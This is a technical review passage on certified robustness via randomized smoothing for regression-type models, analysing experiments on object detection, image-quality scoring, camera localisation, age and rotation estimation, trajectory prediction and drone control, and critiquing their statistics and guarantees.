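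The experiments used average precision, a score from 0 to 100% that rewards finding the objects and penalises false detections. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. For the certified score, the worst box within the proved limits must still pass this test, and no allowed attack may change the label.

| YOLOv3 | Average precision, no attack | Certified average precision |
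|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 48.7% | – |
| Median smoothing, no grouping, sorted by the detector's confidence | 17.6% | 1.2% |
| Median smoothing, grouped and sorted by position | 32.0% | 4.2% |
| The same without the denoiser | 9.5% | 0.4% |

Even the best version lost a third of the detector's performance on clean images, and the team conceded that the certified scores were far below what real applications require. Two other detectors, Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN, were slightly more accurate than YOLOv3 without noise, but their certified scores were only 1.7% and 1.5%. A detector's accuracy on clean images is therefore a poor predictor of its certified score.

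The low score comes more from false detections than from missed objects. On the first 500 images, with a high threshold for reporting a box, the smoothed detector found 16.1% of the objects, and its precision (the share of its boxes that were correct) was 89.3%. At r = 0.36, it was guaranteed to find 9.1% of the objects, more than half of those it found without an attack. But its guaranteed precision fell to 28.9%, because the proof must count every box that an attack might create. At r = 0.10, it was guaranteed to find 13.5% of the objects, and its guaranteed precision was 63.1%.

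Chiang and colleagues also attacked the smoothed detector, and the share of objects it found fell by only 1.1%. They concluded that their bound was probably quite loose. But the attack was weak, because it took 20 steps and estimated the direction of each from only five noisy copies. A stronger attack might have reduced the share further.

Every image needed 2,000 runs of the detector instead of one. Randomised smoothing itself requires these repeated runs, and a trimmed mean of the same outputs would need just as many.

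### Image quality

Image-quality models predict the score people would give a picture. Developers use them to compare video and image software, so someone could cheat by making tiny changes that raise the score without improving the picture. *Stochastic BIQA* (Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) applied median smoothing to five such models on three collections of photographs, again with 2,000 noisy copies per image.

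They tested a weak attack (r = 0.06 with σ = 0.12) and a strong one (r = 0.36 with σ = 0.18). Accuracy here means the rank correlation between a model's scores and human ratings, so the cost of smoothing is the drop in that correlation. The researchers compared plain median smoothing with two versions that denoise the image first. One denoiser had learned only to restore pixels. The other had also learned to preserve the quality scores and the ranking of the images. These are the results for KonIQ, a collection of about 10,000 photographs, averaged over the five models:

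| Method | Lost correlation, weak attack | Certified range, weak attack | Lost correlation, strong attack | Certified range, strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.25 | 1.3% | 0.38 | 5.3% |
| Median with ordinary denoiser | 0.10 | 1.5% | 0.14 | 6.8% |
| Median with specially trained denoiser | 0.06 | 1.0% | 0.09 | 4.3% |

The certified range is the gap between the proved upper and lower limits, as a percentage of the model's whole scale. A gap of 4.3% is small enough to be useful, unlike the detectors' certified scores. One reason is that a quality score is a single number, so the method doesn't have to match boxes. The weak attack is also smaller relative to the noise (0.5σ) than the attack on the detectors (1.44σ). The strong attack is larger (2σ), so a smaller attack cannot explain the narrow range in that case.

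Shumitskaya and colleagues also attacked 100 KonIQ images with changes of up to 0.36. The undefended models' scores rose by an average of 5.0% of their scale, while the smoothed models' scores rose by less than 0.3%, well within the proved limits. But the researchers designed these attacks against the undefended models and reused them on the smoothed ones. An attacker who knew about the smoothing would target the smoothed model directly.

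The defence made scoring an image about 300 times slower. The special denoiser also had to suit the data. When the team trained it on one collection and tested it on another, correlation fell by 0.07 to 0.13, compared with 0.04 after training on three collections.

*FS-IQA* is the only one of these studies to compare the mean, the trimmed mean and the median on the same real models. It tested three models that score a single image and three that compare an image with an original, using 2,000 noisy copies per image. The table gives the rank correlation with human ratings for the three single-image models.

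| Method | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.66 | 0.38 | −0.04 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.66 | 0.38 | −0.04 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.38 | −0.04 |
| Median with ordinary denoiser | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Median with specially trained denoiser | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Noise added to features (*FS-IQA*) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The three averages agree to two decimal places at every noise level, and they also agree on the other three models. According to the paper, this is because quality models rarely produce outliers under noise, so a robust average has nothing to remove. Noise lowers accuracy by making every copy of the picture look worse, so all the outputs share an error that trimming can't correct. A denoiser recovers much of the lost accuracy because it acts before the model produces its outputs.

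These correlations measure accuracy on clean images, so they don't show whether the three averages would have the same certified radius. The theory in the previous section predicts that the radii would differ when trimming is light.

The last row shows the paper's own method, which adds noise to the features a network extracts from the picture instead of to the pixels, so the main network runs only once. Without a certificate, scoring a picture takes 33 milliseconds, compared with about four seconds for the ordinary methods. With a certificate, it takes 6.9 seconds, which is more than plain median smoothing (4.2) but less than the versions with a denoiser (7.9).

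However, the noise levels in that row are not comparable with the others, because noise of 0.5 in the features is a different disturbance from noise of 0.5 in the pixels. The guarantee is also weaker, because the method converts a change in the features into a change in the image by treating the network as linear near the input. This is an approximation, so the radius is an estimate rather than a proved limit. The method also gives no answer for 1.5% of images.

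### Camera location with α-smoothing

Miri Rekavandi and colleagues first tested α-smoothing on a formula with two inputs, at 25 points. They computed radii for 10,000 outputs, then drew random attacks within those radii and applied the trimmed mean to only five outputs with α = 0.35. This trims two outputs from each end and leaves only the median. The result was acceptable almost every time, although the required success probability was only 0.8. Random attacks are much milder than the worst case, so this is weak evidence of how tight the radii are.

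The main experiment tested DSAC*, a system that works out a camera's position from a photograph, on three outdoor scenes from the Cambridge Landmarks collection.

| Scene | Images | Tolerance | Required success P | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Court | 760 | 5 m | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| King's College | 343 | 1 m | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| St Mary's Church | 530 | 5 m | 0.9 | 0.10 |

In each scene, they estimated p_A from 100 outputs and averaged n = 10 outputs with α = 0.35. Their main measure was "certified error", the distance between the predicted and true positions plus a penalty of 1.5 metres when the attack exceeded the image's certified radius. In all three scenes and at every attack size, α-smoothing had a lower median certified error than a single noisy run. In Great Court, it did about as well as the earlier bounded-output method, which had to widen its accepted region by 200%.

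The measure depends heavily on the penalty, which adds 1.5 metres for each image without a certificate. Such an image's error under attack could be far larger, and the tolerance in two of the scenes is 5 metres. The curves are useful for comparing methods but do not bound the actual error.

Some images had no certificate, including every image whose predicted position lay off the camera's path. The paper's examples of uncertified images have poor light, awkward angles or objects blocking the view. A missing certificate can therefore help a user spot a doubtful prediction, at least in these scenes.

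With n = 10 and α = 0.35, αn is 3.5, so it is unclear whether the experiment trimmed three or four outputs from each end. Most software rounds 3.5 to 4, which leaves the middle two outputs and makes the trimmed mean equal to the median. If the software rounded down instead, it averaged the middle four, and the result is very close to the median.

### How much the settings matter

The team varied one setting at a time on 50 random images from Great Court. With α = 0.15 or 0.25 instead of 0.45, the median error was slightly lower for small attacks, because the average used more of the outputs. More trimming lowered the mean error at every attack size. It also gave larger radii, so the penalty began at larger attacks.

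The two error measures disagree because a few images with extreme outputs can dominate the mean error but hardly affect the median error. A user who worries about occasional large mistakes should give more weight to the mean error.

The rounding problem affects this test too, because αn is 1.5, 2.5 and 4.5. Rounding every half upwards would remove all ten outputs at α = 0.45, so the software must have followed another rule. If it rounded halves to the nearest even number, α = 0.15 and α = 0.25 would both remove two outputs from each end and give identical averages.

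By the formula in the previous section, α = 0.15 should also give a smaller radius than a single noisy run. A single run needs an acceptance probability of 0.8 to meet P = 0.8, but each of ten outputs needs 0.92 if one is trimmed from each end, or 0.84 if two are. Light trimming of so few outputs therefore weakens the certificate, though it can improve the answer.

Averaging 20 or 30 outputs instead of 10 made little difference. Using more outputs to estimate p_A (50, 100 or 200) gave larger radii, while requiring higher confidence gave smaller ones.

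The main results use 75% confidence, far below the 99.9% that Voráček describes as standard for classifiers. At 75%, the estimate of p_A may be too high for as many as one image in four, or 190 of the 760 images in Great Court. The sensitivity test covered confidence levels only up to 95%.

The effect on the radius can be calculated. The table assumes the Great Court settings with four outputs trimmed from each end.

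| Acceptable outputs out of 100 | Radius at 75% confidence | Radius at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.00σ | 0.56σ |
| 100 | 1.75σ | 1.05σ |

Even a perfect set of 100 outputs gives a radius of only 0.088 at 75% confidence, since σ is 0.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to that radius could change one colour value by 22 of its 255 levels, or all 1.23 million values by about a fiftieth of a level each. At 99.9% confidence, the largest possible radius is 0.053. The radii are small partly because the experiments used only 100 outputs, and 100,000 would allow much larger radii for very stable images.

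### Certifying the mean from its variance and slope

In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Jie Zhang and Natalie Frank keep the ordinary mean and use the measured variation in the outputs to bound how far an attack can move it. They aim to prove that the mean under attack stays within a tolerance ε of the mean without an attack.

An attack changes how often each noisy copy occurs. Let w be the factor by which a copy becomes more or less likely. The change in the mean is then the average, over unattacked copies, of each output's distance from the mean multiplied by w − 1. A standard inequality, named after Cauchy and Schwarz, says that this average cannot exceed the standard deviation of the outputs, s, times the standard deviation of w. For Gaussian noise the latter is √(e^(r²/σ²) − 1), which gives the limit on the mean quoted earlier. Setting that limit equal to ε and solving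 for r gives the certified radius

$$r = \sigma\sqrt{\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{s^2}\right)}.$$

If the predicted ages of a face have a standard deviation of three years and the tolerance is six years, the radius is 1.27σ. The worst possible model's output rises in proportion to w, so it changes most where the attack makes copies more common.

The slope of the smoothed model can tighten the limit. Call its steepness G. The outputs then split into a straight-line part, which an attack of length r can move by at most rG, and a remainder with variance s² − σ²G². The mean can move by at most

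$$rG + \sqrt{s^2 - \sigma^2G^2}\,\sqrt{e^{r^2/\sigma^2} - 1 - r^2/\sigma^2}.$$

When r is small compared with σ, the last factor is much smaller than its counterpart in the variance bound. At r = 0.28σ, for example, it is 0.056 instead of 0.29. A model with a gentle slope can therefore get a useful radius even when its outputs are widely scattered, which encourages the user to add a lot of noise.

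Zhang and Frank also derive a tighter version for outputs with known limits, which must be solved numerically. They used that version for images and the formula above for three simple functions of two inputs. On those functions, the mean radius over ten test points was 8% to 141% larger than that of α-smoothing across all six settings. Neither method's radii exceeded the true radii, which the researchers could closely approximate.

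### Digit rotation

The first image task was to estimate the angle of a rotated handwritten digit to within 10°. The test used 100 images, 10,000 noisy copies of each and five noise levels. For α-smoothing, the researchers tried α = 0.35 and α = 0.49. The mean radius was 0.210 for the new method and 0.120 for α-smoothing, with each method at its best noise level. The new method had the larger radius on 94 images, and α-smoothing certified nothing on six.

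The results by noise level are less one-sided. (The confidence levels differ slightly between columns, and from those behind the figure of 0.210.)

| Noise level σ | Variance only | Variance and slope | α-smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.090 | 0.078 | 0.120 |
| 0.12 | 0.058 | 0.068 | 0.049 |
| 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.081 | 0.002 |
| 0.50 | 0.059 | 0.156 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.064 | 0.207 | 0 |

α-smoothing has the largest radius at the lowest noise level, and it might do better with even less noise. The new method does better than α-smoothing by using more than ten times as much noise. Without the slope, the new method does worse than α-smoothing when each is at its best noise level.

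Noise at σ = 0.75 makes the individual predictions almost meaningless. By the variance formula, a radius of only 0.064 implies that the outputs have a standard deviation of at least about 117°, compared with 104° for angles chosen completely at random. At this noise level α-smoothing also fails, which means that at most about half of the outputs fell within 10° of the original prediction.

The paper reports that 95 of the 100 images had both a radius of at least 0.15 and a prediction within 10° of the truth. The ordinary mean of such scattered angles could hardly be that accurate, because it would lie much too close to zero for most rotations. The reported accuracy is more likely that of the model without noise, or of a circular mean, which averages directions instead of numbers. The certificate covers only the ordinary mean, which may be stable but too far from the true angle to be useful.

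Computing that mean accurately also takes many outputs. With a standard deviation of 117°, the mean of 100 outputs has a random error of about 12°, which is more than the whole tolerance. With 10,000 outputs, the error is about 1.2°.

### Age estimation

The second task was to estimate a person's age from a photograph to within six years. Zhang and Frank ran an existing age model on 100 images of 64 by 64 pixels, with 5,000 noisy copies of each. All the methods had their largest mean radius at σ = 0.75, the highest noise level tested, and α-smoothing again did best with α = 0.49.

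| Method | Mean radius |
|---|---|
| Variance only | 1.651 |
| Variance and slope | 2.152 |
| α-smoothing | 0.817 |

The new method had a larger radius than α-smoothing on 76 of the 100 images, by 1.83 on average. On the other 24, α-smoothing had the larger radius, by 0.23 on average. Most of the difference comes from the 59 images for which α-smoothing certified nothing.

Those 59 failures probably have little to do with trimming. The mean of 0.817 includes 59 zeros, so the other 41 images had an average radius of about 1.99, close to the new method's overall average. A radius that large requires about 99.7% of the noisy outputs to be acceptable, but at most about 54% were acceptable for the 59 failures. The simplest explanation is that the noisy outputs for each image cluster tightly, but the cluster often lies more than six years from the prediction without noise.

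That matters because α-smoothing centres its accepted region on the original model's prediction, whereas the new method centres its tolerance on the smoothed model's prediction. If noise shifts every prediction by ten years, α-smoothing gives no certificate and the new method gives a large one. The large certificate is useful to someone who relies only on the smoothed model and wants to know whether an attack can change its prediction. Someone who trusts the original model would be better served by α-smoothing, because they would want to know that the noise has already shifted the prediction.

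The original model's average error was 6.7 years. According to the paper, adding more noise enlarges the radius but also increases the smoothed model's error. Choosing the noise level by radius alone therefore favours stability over accuracy for every method in the table.

### How far to trust the comparison

The 90% figure used for α-smoothing was P, the chance that each new trimmed mean is acceptable under attack, whereas the 90% used for the new method was the confidence that the computed radius is correct. The new method's guarantee applies to the mean of infinitely many outputs, so a user who averages a finite number has to allow for random error separately.

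The new method's confidence intervals are approximate, and one published example suggests that they can be uninformative. For a face with a predicted age of about 28, at σ = 0.06, the paper reports an output variance of 0.971 and a squared slope of 769. Under the paper's theory, the squared slope cannot exceed the variance divided by σ², which is 270. The input has 12,288 values and the estimate used 10,000 noisy copies, so most of the 769 is probably sampling error. The reported radius of 0.1088 equals the one the variance formula gives with a tolerance of five years, so measuring the slope did not improve the result for this image.

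This problem affects the two tasks differently. On ages, the variance alone was enough to beat α-smoothing. On digits, the whole advantage comes from the slope, but the slope is easier to estimate because a digit image has only 784 pixels.

The researchers also attacked the smoothed digit model at σ = 0.5. On 18 of the 100 images, they found no successful attack of length 5.0 or less. On the other 82, the shortest successful attack was on average 3.4 times as long as the certified radius. In two cases it was shorter than the certified radius, which was too large by factors of 2.6 and 1.5. The paper attributes these two errors to estimation error, which is plausible at 95% confidence.

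Another possible cause is that the test did not check exactly what the method had certified. The attack measured changes in the circular mean, but the certificate limits changes in the ordinary mean. The failure rate could also be higher than 2%, because the search may have missed some successful attacks.

Neither image task included the extreme outputs that trimming is meant to handle. Angles lie between −180° and 180°, and the researchers gave their method an age range of 0 to 116. Suppose an age model's outputs have a standard deviation of half a year, except for 1% that are failures with the value 1,000. With a tolerance of six years, the failures would reduce the variance formula's radius from 2.23σ to 0.06σ. The radius for α-smoothing with α = 0.49 and 500 outputs would be 2.23σ if the user knew p_A to be 0.99, and it would be the same if the failures had the value 1,000,000.

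## Experiments where the outputs form several groups

Trimming discards the most extreme outputs on the assumption that they are the most likely to be wrong. That makes sense when those outputs have wrong exponents, but sometimes a model should give very different answers to the same input. A driver who wants to turn left across traffic may go now or wait for an oncoming car to pass, and a good model of that driver will predict each some of the time. Averaging the two predictions gives a car that stops halfway across the junction, which the driver is unlikely to do.

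### Six outputs at 0 and four at 10

Suppose a model predicts how many metres a car will move into a junction in the next few seconds. Six of its ten outputs are 0 (the car waits) and four are 10 (the car turns). The mean is 4. Removing two outputs from each end leaves four zeros and two tens, which average 3.33. Removing three from each end gives 2.5, and removing four leaves only two zeros, so the trimmed mean is 0, the same as the median. Unlike the other averages, 0 is a distance the car might move, but reporting only 0 leaves out the 40% chance that the car will be in the way.

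The next table shows what happens when the proportions change.

| Outputs at 10, out of ten | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 2 | 0 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 | 6.67 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Median (k = 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Near an even split, moving one output from 0 to 10 raises the mean by 1, the trimmed means by 1.67 and 2.5, and the median by 5. With many outputs, as long as each group's share is larger than α, the trimmed mean changes 1/(1 − 2α) times as fast as the mean when outputs move between groups. Trimming therefore makes an average more sensitive to the balance between two large groups, even though it reduces the effect of how extreme a few outliers are.

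An attacker can exploit this. The lemma behind the smoothing proofs implies that an attack of length 0.5σ can raise the share of tens from 40% to at most 59.7%. With unlimited outputs, an increase of that size would move the mean from 4 to 6.0 and the median from 0 to 10. The trimmed mean would move from 3.3 to 6.6 for α = 0.2 and from 2.5 to 7.4 for α = 0.3.

Chance has a similar effect in small samples. If the true share of tens is 40%, the median of ten outputs is 0 in 63% of samples, 5 in 20% and 10 in 17%. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* works through a case with 30 outputs and α = 0.4, where 40% of the outputs lie near −3 and 60% near 3. Trimming leaves only six outputs, so the average falls close to one of seven evenly spaced levels, depending on how many of the six come from each group. Under the binomial distribution, it falls between the groups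 about 40% of the time. Drawing more outputs or trimming less removes the separate levels, but the average then falls between the groups.

### Mean smoothing of driving predictions

The same six researchers had earlier tested the plain mean on driving models in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*. In that paper, an attacker slightly alters the recent movements of the car it drives to mislead another car's prediction model. The attacker changes the car's acceleration and steering, so that a real car could drive the altered path, and these changes shift the car's past positions by up to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 metre.

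The team tested two prediction models, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, on each of two datasets. L-GAP comes from a driving simulator in which people turn left in front of an oncoming car, and rounD consists of recordings from German roundabouts. The defence averaged the predictions for 20 noisy copies of the input, with noise added either to the recorded positions or to the controls (acceleration and steering). The team measured the average distance in metres between predicted and actual positions.

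Each model had one kind of noise that reduced its error under every attack on both datasets without retraining: position noise for Trajectron++ and control noise for ADAPT. Both were at the lowest level tested, which corresponds to σ = 0.25 metres.

| Data and model | No attack, original | No attack, smoothed | 1 m attack, original | 1 m attack, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-GAP, Trajectron++ | 0.47 | 0.47 | 2.06 | 2.02 |
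| L-GAP, ADAPT | 1.17 | 1.16 | 2.95 | 1.43 |
| rounD, Trajectron++ | 0.12 | 0.34 | 6.34 | 2.71 |
| rounD, ADAPT | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The reduction in error ranges from almost nothing to more than half. The clearest drawback is on the rounD dataset, where smoothing nearly tripled Trajectron++'s error on unattacked inputs.

The wrong kind of noise makes predictions less accurate. With position noise at the same level, ADAPT's error on rounD rose from 0.54 to 1.50 metres without an attack and from 0.75 to 1.64 metres under the strongest one. Too much noise increases the error even more. On L-GAP, position noise at σ = 1 metre raised ADAPT's error without an attack from 1.17 to 6.58 metres. The best settings came from the test results, so anyone using a new model would first have to find its setting on separate data.

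Training the model on noisy inputs sometimes helped a lot. Without it, control noise worked poorly for Trajectron++ on rounD, with an error of 4.88 metres under the strongest attack. The training reduced that error to 1.10 metres, but it made ADAPT slightly worse.

These errors are a poor measure of whether the averaged predictions were plausible. If cars wait 60% of the time and otherwise move 10 metres, always predicting 4 metres gives an average error of 4.8 metres. Picking 0 or 10 at random in those proportions gives the same error, although each prediction is something a car might do. The team did not test a trimmed mean here and left α-smoothing to future work.

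### Trimming within each group

The team designed clustered α-smoothing to avoid averages that fall between groups. It sorts the outputs for the noisy copies into groups and computes a trimmed mean for each group. It keeps each mean, with a weight equal to its group's share of the outputs. For the ten outputs above, the result is 0 with weight 60% and 10 with weight 40%. To produce a single prediction, the method picks one of the trimmed means at random according to the weights. With only one group, it is the same as ordinary α-smoothing.

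The guarantee builds on the one for α-smoothing, which counts the outputs outside an accepted region. Here each group l has its own accepted region, R_l, and the method succeeds if the trimmed mean it picks lies in its group's region. Suppose s of the n outputs fall in group l. The method picks that group with probability s/n, and the group's trimmed mean is certain to be acceptable if at most αs of its outputs (rounded down) lie outside R_l. Adding up over the groups and over the possible values of s gives

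$$\text{chance of success} \;\ge\; \sum_{l}\sum_{s=1}^{n} \frac{s}{n}\;\Pr(s \text{ outputs in group } l)\;\Pr(\text{at most } \lfloor \alpha s \rfloor \text{ of them outside } R_l).$$

Both probabilities are binomial and depend on the attack, which can move outputs out of the accepted regions and between groups. The lemma limits each change. The proof then takes the worst combination of group sizes that adds up to 100%.

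More groups weaken the result because the proof applies the lemma to each region separately. Suppose the accepted regions contain 90% of the outputs in total and the attack has length 0.5σ. With one region, at least 78% of the outputs stay inside it. With two regions of 45% each, the lemma guarantees only 26.6% for each, or 53% in total. With three regions of 30% each, the guaranteed total falls to 46%.

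With unlimited outputs and α = 0.25, the proved chance of success is close to 1 for the single region, because at most 22% of the outputs are unacceptable. For two equal groups it is close to 0, because almost half of each group might be unacceptable. The comparison makes the single region look better than it should, because that region has to be an interval and so would include the gap between the groups. But some of the loss is avoidable, because applying the lemma to both regions together shows that at least 78% of the outputs stay in one or the other. No attack can therefore reduce both to 26.6% at once. The theorem doesn't use this fact, and the paper lists tighter bounds as future work.

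Estimating the probabilities also becomes harder, because each group needs three statistical limits and all of them must share the failure probability η. The paper's algorithm appears to use the same outputs to place the regions and to count how many outputs fall inside them. A second batch of outputs would fix this, as with the centre of the region in α-smoothing.

A more difficult condition is that the groups must have the same boundaries for every input the attacker might produce. The paper sets the boundaries using outputs for inputs near the unattacked one. A car on the road receives only the attacked input, and if it recomputes the groups from that, the boundaries may differ from those in the proof.

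### Decisions at a junction

The team tested the method on 200 inputs from L-GAP with a third prediction model, TrajFlow. Each prediction gives the other car's position at 20 moments over the next two seconds. The simulated car went ahead if the smoothed model gave a probability above 95% that the other driver would stay. The team counted the decision as risky if the recording showed that the other driver had gone.

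| Method | Risky decisions | Distance to the noisy model's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.5% | 4.70 |
| Trimmed mean | 16.5% | 5.18 |
| Clustered α-smoothing | 2.5% | 3.80 |

The risky decisions occurred on 15, 33 and 5 inputs. The gap between 33 and 5 is far too large to be chance. The gap between 15 and 5 is about 2.3 standard errors if the two counts are independent, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. A low rate is useful only if the car still goes when it safely can, since a car that never moved would make no risky decisions.

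According to the paper, the mean and the trimmed mean often give overconfident predictions of what the other driver will do, because both merge the two behaviours into one. The ten-output example suggests that the trimmed mean did worse because trimming removes some of the warnings of a turn along with any errors. When three of ten outputs predict a turn, the mean is 3 but the trimmed mean with k = 2 is 1.67, which looks more like a car that is waiting.

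The distances in the last column measure the root-mean-square distance that the outputs of one distribution would have to move to match another. Clustering reduced this distance by 27% compared with the trimmed mean and by 19% compared with the mean. The target is the distribution of the original model's outputs on noisy inputs, which the paper's abstract calls the "groundtruth distribution", though it may itself be wrong. A method that did no averaging would have a distance of zero, so a small distance does not indicate robustness.

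This measure also favours the mean over the trimmed mean almost by definition, because the squared distance from a distribution to a single fixed value is the variance plus the squared gap between that value and the mean. For the six zeros and four tens, the distance is 4.90 to the mean, 4.94 to the trimmed mean with k = 2, and 6.32 to the median. The ranking of 4.70 and 5.18 would therefore be expected even if trimming had worked exactly as intended. The risky decisions are better evidence against trimming here.

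### Flying a drone between obstacles

The second experiment used a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that had to reach a goal through a field of obstacles in random wind. Its controller had learned by trial and error, and at some positions it chose between two accelerations, one for each way around an obstacle. Averaging the two accelerations sends the drone straight at the obstacle. The smoothed controllers used 30 noisy copies and α = 0.2.

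The two versions of *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* picture different runs of 100 flights from one starting point.

| Controller | Crashes, earlier version | Crashes, current version |
|---|---|---|
| Unsmoothed | 28 | 36 |
| Trimmed mean | 48 | 41 |
| Clustered α-smoothing | 9 | 10 |

Crashes fall from 41 to 10 in the current version, a reduction of 76%, but the abstract gives 90%. The earlier version gave 81%, which matches its fall from 48 to 9. The 90% probably comes from an average over 100 simulations of 100 flights each, which the current version shows in its figure beside the pictured run.

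A single run seldom differs from the average by this much. If the trimmed controller crashed on 41% of flights and clustering prevented 90% of those crashes, ten or more crashes in 100 clustered flights would happen only about 1% of the time. Either the pictured run is unusual or the averages come from somewhat different conditions. A reduction of about three quarters is the safer estimate.

All of these percentages compare clustering with the trimmed mean, which is a poor choice for this task. Compared with the unsmoothed controller, clustering prevented 72% of crashes in the current version's run and 68% in the earlier one. That is still a large improvement, probably because averaging within a group removes random variation from the controller's actions without mixing the two routes. It is less clear whether the trimmed mean is worse than no smoothing. The difference between 28 and 48 crashes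 is about three standard errors, but the difference between 36 and 41 could easily be chance.

The team also compared the smoothed controllers with the original one at 10,000 random positions. Where the original had two real alternatives, the trimmed mean's actions were on average 2.49 away from the original's and those of clustered α-smoothing were 1.49 away, by the distance measure used in the driving test. Where the original had only one, the two methods did about equally well, so grouping does little harm in that case.

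As in α-smoothing, the guarantee applies to each answer separately, and a flight can take 64 actions. If each action were acceptable with probability 99%, independently of the others, all 64 would be acceptable 53% of the time.

### When only one answer will do

One objection is that many users need a single answer. A car can't brake and accelerate at once, and a shop has to order a specific amount of stock. If the ten outputs were demand forecasts and the shop wanted the expected value, the plain mean of 4 would be correct even though 4 never occurs.

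When an answer between the groups makes no sense, a user could return the trimmed mean of the largest group. This is a vote among groups, so the classifier formula of Cohen and colleagues applies if the group boundaries are fixed in advance. With shares of 60% and 40%, the larger group provably stays the largest under any attack shorter than 0.25σ. With shares of 90% and 10%, the limit is 1.28σ. Like the median, this answer jumps from 0 to 10 when the other group becomes the larger one, and it gives no information about the smaller group.

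*TrajRS*, which predicts where pedestrians will walk, returns one of the model's actual outputs instead of an average. For one of its two guarantees, it chooses the medoid, the predicted path with the smallest total distance to all the others. For single numbers, the medoid is essentially the median, so it has the same jump as the median.

Bahari and colleagues' guarantee covers only the predicted path closest to the true one. That is useful for comparing models on recorded data, but someone driving a car does not know which path that is. *TrajRS* can also certify that practically all of the predicted paths are close to the truth, which is much harder for models that predict varied paths. In one street scene, with a tolerance of 2 metres, two of four models had a certified radius of 0.73 metres and the other two had none. Those two needed a tolerance of 5 metres to reach 0.70 and 0.56 metres.

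Keeping the groups separate until a decision is made is often better. If a collision is 100 times as bad as a wait, a car should go only when the chance that the other driver turns is below 1%. This rule gives a single action, but applying it requires the 60% and the 40%, which can't be recovered from either 4 or 0. The 95% threshold in the junction test works the same way.

### Who decides what counts as a group

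All of this depends on finding the right groups, which the paper lists as a limitation. In the driving test, the researchers wrote the grouping rule by hand. It tags predictions that barely move as "stay" and those that move far enough in the turning direction as "go", then assigns every prediction to the group whose typical endpoint is nearer. This is reasonable for a junction with two known options. But the risky decisions depended on the same two behaviours, so the test measures how well clustering works when someone already knows what to look for.

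The drone experiment is more demanding because it used an algorithm, DBSCAN, to find the groups. DBSCAN joins outputs that have enough neighbours within a chosen distance. The team set that distance to 0.45 and the number of neighbours to 50, in a sample of 4,000 outputs, and merged the smallest groups if there were more than three. Too large a distance would merge the two routes into one group, so that the average would again point at the obstacle, while too small a distance might split a single group into several and weaken the guarantee. The simple regions the guarantee needs cannot separate groups with interlocking shapes, such as two crescents.

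Grouping also makes some errors harder to remove. Suppose a language model answers 52 on 90% of its runs and writes the wrong exponent, giving 520, on the other 10%. An ordinary trimmed mean with α = 0.2 returns 52 if there are enough outputs. Clustered α-smoothing would probably find two tight groups and return 520 one time in ten. Isolated outliers are less of a problem because the method assigns each one to the nearest group, where trimming can remove it.

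Some defences for language models discard small groups of outputs, on the grounds that an attack's effects tend to show up there. The clustered α-smoothing paper rejects this for driving and flying, where a rare behaviour may be the dangerous one. A rare turn and a repeated mistake look the same in the outputs, so the user needs outside knowledge to tell them apart, such as what a car at that junction can do or how often the model has produced that kind of answer when it was wrong.
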